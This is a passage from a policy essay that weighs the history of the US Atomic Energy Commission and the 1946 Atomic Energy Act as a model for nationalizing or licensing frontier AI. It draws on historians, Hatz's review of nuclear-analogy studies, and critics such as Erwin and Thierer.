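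AI already has users, and Koonin lists oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers among the people who would resist limits on its development. He doubts that any administration could hold out against them for long. A commission could leave existing models available, so most of the resistance would come when it withheld better ones. The nuclear precedent supports his doubt. In 1953, once utilities and equipment makers saw a possible market, they told Congress that secrecy was holding them back, and Congress rewrote the law the next year.

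An article in The Spectator Australia compares AI with electricity, which governments regulate one use at a time. It likens the AEC to a Department of Electricity with power over every wire and appliance. The comparison works well for AI in lending or medicine, where regulators already know the industry, but less well for a model that can break into computer networks, because the model has that ability whatever the customer bought it for.

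### How close the rivals are

When Truman signed the 1946 Act, only the United States had the atomic bomb. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck 1983) records that an Air Force unit detected fallout from a Soviet test in early September 1949. The American monopoly had lasted just over three years under the Act, despite the strictest secrecy law the country had ever had.

The American lead in AI is shorter. In 2024 Convergence's researchers cited the defence analyst Paul Scharre's estimate that Chinese models were 18 months behind. By August 2026 Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source models only a few months behind. These judgements come from different people and are not a measured trend, but both figures are well under three years. A new commission that needed nine months to write its first rules might use up most of the lead before it licensed anyone.

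Some parts of the Act can still make sense when the lead is small. Rules for guarding model weights become more valuable when a thief could use the weights to catch up. But limits on training become riskier, because a foreign laboratory could overtake an American one that is waiting for approval. The lead in chipmaking was longer. Convergence's researchers put China five to ten years behind in 2024, which supports controlling chip exports, as the government already does, but not government ownership of models.

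Klyman and Piliero also note that, unlike atomic energy, AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Congress passed the 1946 Act within a year of Hiroshima, and it might not have accepted a federal monopoly without that shock. Röhrlich warns against overstating the bombing's influence, since governments took more than a decade to create an international agency. But creating that agency required hostile states to agree, while the Act needed only the agreement of Congress and the president. They have not agreed on a comparable law for AI.

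### What researchers have taken from the nuclear precedent

The comparison now has its own academic literature. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University in Sweden identified 43 studies that drew lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions and made recommendations. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined nuclear terms, such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", with artificial intelligence, and found further titles in the reference lists.

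She sorts the studies by the problem they address. Some cover the years around the discovery of fission, when scientists first saw its possible consequences. Others deal with rivalry and deterrence, international bodies, or safety rules within a single country. The studies mostly agree on how AI differs from nuclear technology: it is software, it moves faster, private industry leads it, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and governments disagree on how dangerous it is.

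Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful despite all this. Researchers can borrow its vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, and they can learn from plans that failed. The comparison also makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones about atomic energy. For example, Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, took the idea of international control to Churchill and Roosevelt before the bomb was finished.

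This is a sensible defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support copying the 1946 Act, because a reader can learn from the AEC's mistakes without wanting another AEC. Hatz's method also favoured work that found the comparison useful. She excluded writing that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, so she would probably have left out a brief argument that the two technologies have little in common.

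The studies of domestic safety draw on the NRC, the aviation regulator and nuclear liability law, which all apply to private companies. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic. In her review, the Baruch Plan is the example most similar to the 1946 monopoly. This American proposal of June 1946 called for an international body to control uranium supplies and run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. Buck says the plan influenced the 1946 Act, because Congress likewise put development, production and control in a single agency.

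The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In one of the studies Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues explain that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. A purely domestic monopoly would not need China's consent, but China would still have to decide how to respond if the American government took direct control of the best models.

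### Weapons before electricity

James Erwin, who worked on telecommunications policy at the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform, answered Jennings in a 2023 article in The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He calls the AEC a "cautionary tale". He says it put bombs ahead of electricity, which could have become almost free over time, and that it tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it. He writes that by the 1970s the AEC had discredited nuclear energy so badly that Congress abolished the agency, and that the public backlash eventually reached the industry too.

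Historians agree with him about the bombs. Buck, who wrote her history for the Energy Department, says that military programmes took most of the commission's time and budget for two decades. In October 1950 the commission began a three-year, $3 billion expansion of its plants, one of the largest peacetime federal construction projects ever.

David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, hoped to develop peaceful uses of the atom, but the Cold War soon forced him to spend most of the commission's resources on weapons. After the Soviet Union's first atomic test, the commission's committee of outside scientists advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, and Lilienthal resigned two weeks later.

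This episode is a stronger objection to Jennings's proposal than anything Erwin says about electricity. The Humane AI Commission he proposed in 2023 would also have been a civilian body led by experts. A president who feared that China was about to overtake the United States could have told it to build the most powerful model possible, as Truman told the AEC to build a bigger bomb.

Erwin is much less convincing on cheap power. Nuclear plants were certain to cost more to build and run than coal or oil plants, and forecasts from the early 1950s showed no urgent need for nuclear power. Lewis Strauss, a later chairman of the AEC, predicted in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", but Walker and Wellock call this "a flight of fancy" that neither his agency nor the industry shared.

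The dates do not show that public ownership was the obstacle either. Engineers at the commission's Idaho test station produced a token amount of electricity from a reactor in December 1951. A small Soviet plant at Obninsk began supplying power in 1954, Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956, and the first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, followed in late 1957. The Soviet and British governments owned their plants, and Calder Hall also made plutonium for bombs, yet both plants were running before Shippingport.

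Some military work helped civilian nuclear power. Shippingport's design came from reactors the Navy had developed for submarines, and reactors of the same type later became common in the American power industry.

Walker and Wellock describe a cautious response from companies when Congress ended the government monopoly in 1954, which suggests that the monopoly had not been the main thing holding them back. Within a year, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for reactors, three of them with government help. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government provided more. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of coverage. By 1962 six sizeable power reactors were running, but the 14 in operation or under construction still could not compete with ordinary power stations.

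Some politicians at the time drew the opposite conclusion to Erwin's. In 1956 two Democrats on the joint committee, impatient with private industry, introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself. The bill narrowly failed.

Erwin credits the NRC with allowing most of today's plants during its first 15 years, but utilities had ordered nearly all of them while the AEC was still in charge. In its summary of his article, Americans for Tax Reform claims that nationalizing nuclear energy and the internet delayed progress "by decades", although the ban on private power reactors lasted eight years.

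His example of the internet is even weaker. He says government gatekeeping delayed it by as much as 17 years, from the first work on a military network in 1966 to 1983, when separate networks adopted a common protocol. But those 17 years include the time it took to invent the technology, and the Defense Department also paid for much of the work on the protocol.

Erwin also recalls that the government paid Samuel Langley to build a flying machine in 1903, but the Wright brothers succeeded nine days after his last failure, having spent about $2,000. The example is a stronger argument against the 1946 Act than Erwin makes it, because the government had not forbidden anyone else to try. Under a licensing monopoly, the Wrights would have needed permission from the people who were backing Langley.

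### Fallout, and a reactor near Detroit

Erwin has a stronger case on radiation. By the early 1960s, Walker and Wellock report, a bitter dispute about fallout from bomb tests had made Americans uneasy about radiation from any source, including power plants. Scientists knew little about the effects of small doses. The government would have tested bombs even if all power plants had been privately owned, so private ownership would not have prevented the fallout. But the same agency tested the weapons, told people the tests were safe and promoted nuclear power, so distrust of the tests could easily spread to nuclear power.

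The 1954 Act made this worse. Under the 1946 Act, the commission had no private power plants to regulate. The new law required it to run the weapons programme, promote commercial reactors and protect the public from them. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby said he feared nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was more complicated than that of an ordinary reactor. The AEC's independent panel of safety experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the agency was still considering the permit, Strauss told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

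The commission approved construction by three votes to one. It offered to show the joint committee the panel's report only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel permanent, requiring it to publish its reports on licences, and requiring public hearings on every reactor. The plant eventually opened, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

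The AEC wrote careful safety rules and admitted that accidents could happen, but it found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. An AI agency that also had to keep America ahead of China could make the same mistake even if everyone acted in good faith. The Detroit case also supports having a strong congressional committee, because the one overseeing the AEC found out about the warning and forced the agency to be more open.

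### The broader case against nationalization

Adam Thierer, of R Street, relies on the history of airlines, telephones and broadcasting instead of the AEC. He objects to both government shareholdings and outright takeovers because he thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches survived. He argues that competition lets people find out what works, and that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago.

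Even a small government stake can change a company's decisions. The Trump administration recently used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That may have been good for the town, but a government with similar power over an AI company could just as easily make it keep an unsafe product because many voters' jobs depended on it, or drop a safe one because it annoyed the president.

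Of Thierer's arguments, the one about speech depends most on the nature of AI. A language model answers questions about politics, and its owner can influence the answers, whereas a reactor produces electricity whoever owns it. Thierer cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. Because those broadcasters were private companies, the example counts against licensing AI as much as against government ownership, and supporters of an NRC for AI must also answer it.

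His praise of experiment will not persuade anyone who thinks some experiments could kill many people. Instead of state ownership, he suggests broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everybody. Taxes could address Senator Sanders's worry about who gets rich, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. General rules would stop it only if they applied before the release, which raises the question of licensing again.

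### Ownership, secrecy or plain difficulty

De La Bruyère and Picarsic view the same history much more favourably, arguing in The National Interest that the federal framework let the United States lead "safely and securely". This is partly fair, since American reactor designs spread around the world and no American power plant has had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. But Congress had to abolish the regulator they admire after the public lost confidence in it, and they don't compare the United States with a country that governed atomic energy differently.

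They also praise the 1954 Act, while Erwin blames the AEC for almost everything from 1946 to 1974. Testing the 1946 model requires knowing what its monopoly did between 1946 and 1954, and whether any harm came from public ownership, secrecy, or the difficulty of building reactors.

The most direct evidence concerns secrecy. At the joint committee's 1953 hearings on peaceful uses, companies said they could make progress only if Congress gave them better access to technical data. They had an interest in saying so, but the complaint is believable, because even a company allowed to own a reactor in 1946 could not have designed one without the data. If Congress had instead published the data on reactors and kept the plants under government ownership, the commission's contractors might have built much the same machines, with more outsiders able to check their work.

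The benefits of secrecy are harder to find. In one of the studies that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord stresses how badly Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project. He infers that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first bombs, the main ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The 1946 Act's rules kept American companies from learning things that Moscow already partly knew from this spying. But most of the spying took place before the Act, so it doesn't prove that the rules failed.

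The change of law in 1954 is a poor natural experiment because too much else changed at about the same time. Buck notes that by then the government had enough uranium for its weapons and could spare some for other purposes. Engineers had several more years of experience with reactors, and officials had begun to worry that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead. Any of these could explain why civilian power advanced faster after 1954. Hatz mentions the underlying problem, which is that the atomic age happened only once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone under another law.

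Technical difficulty probably explains most of nuclear power's slow start, since progress stayed slow after Congress relaxed the rules on both plants and data. The 1946 Act did limited damage to business because it banned an industry that hardly anyone could have started. This offers supporters of an AI monopoly only limited reassurance, because frontier AI companies already have products and customers. A similar ban would do far more damage today, and the AEC's early years can't be used to estimate how much.

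The AEC's early years show that a federal monopoly can build things quickly when a president wants them. By the end of 1953 the commission had tested more than thirty weapons devices, including the first hydrogen device, and had produced very little electricity. That record might encourage someone who wants the government to build powerful AI before China does. But Jennings wanted a commission that would keep the technology under control. The AEC came closest to that under the 1946 Act when its scientists advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and Truman rejected their advice.
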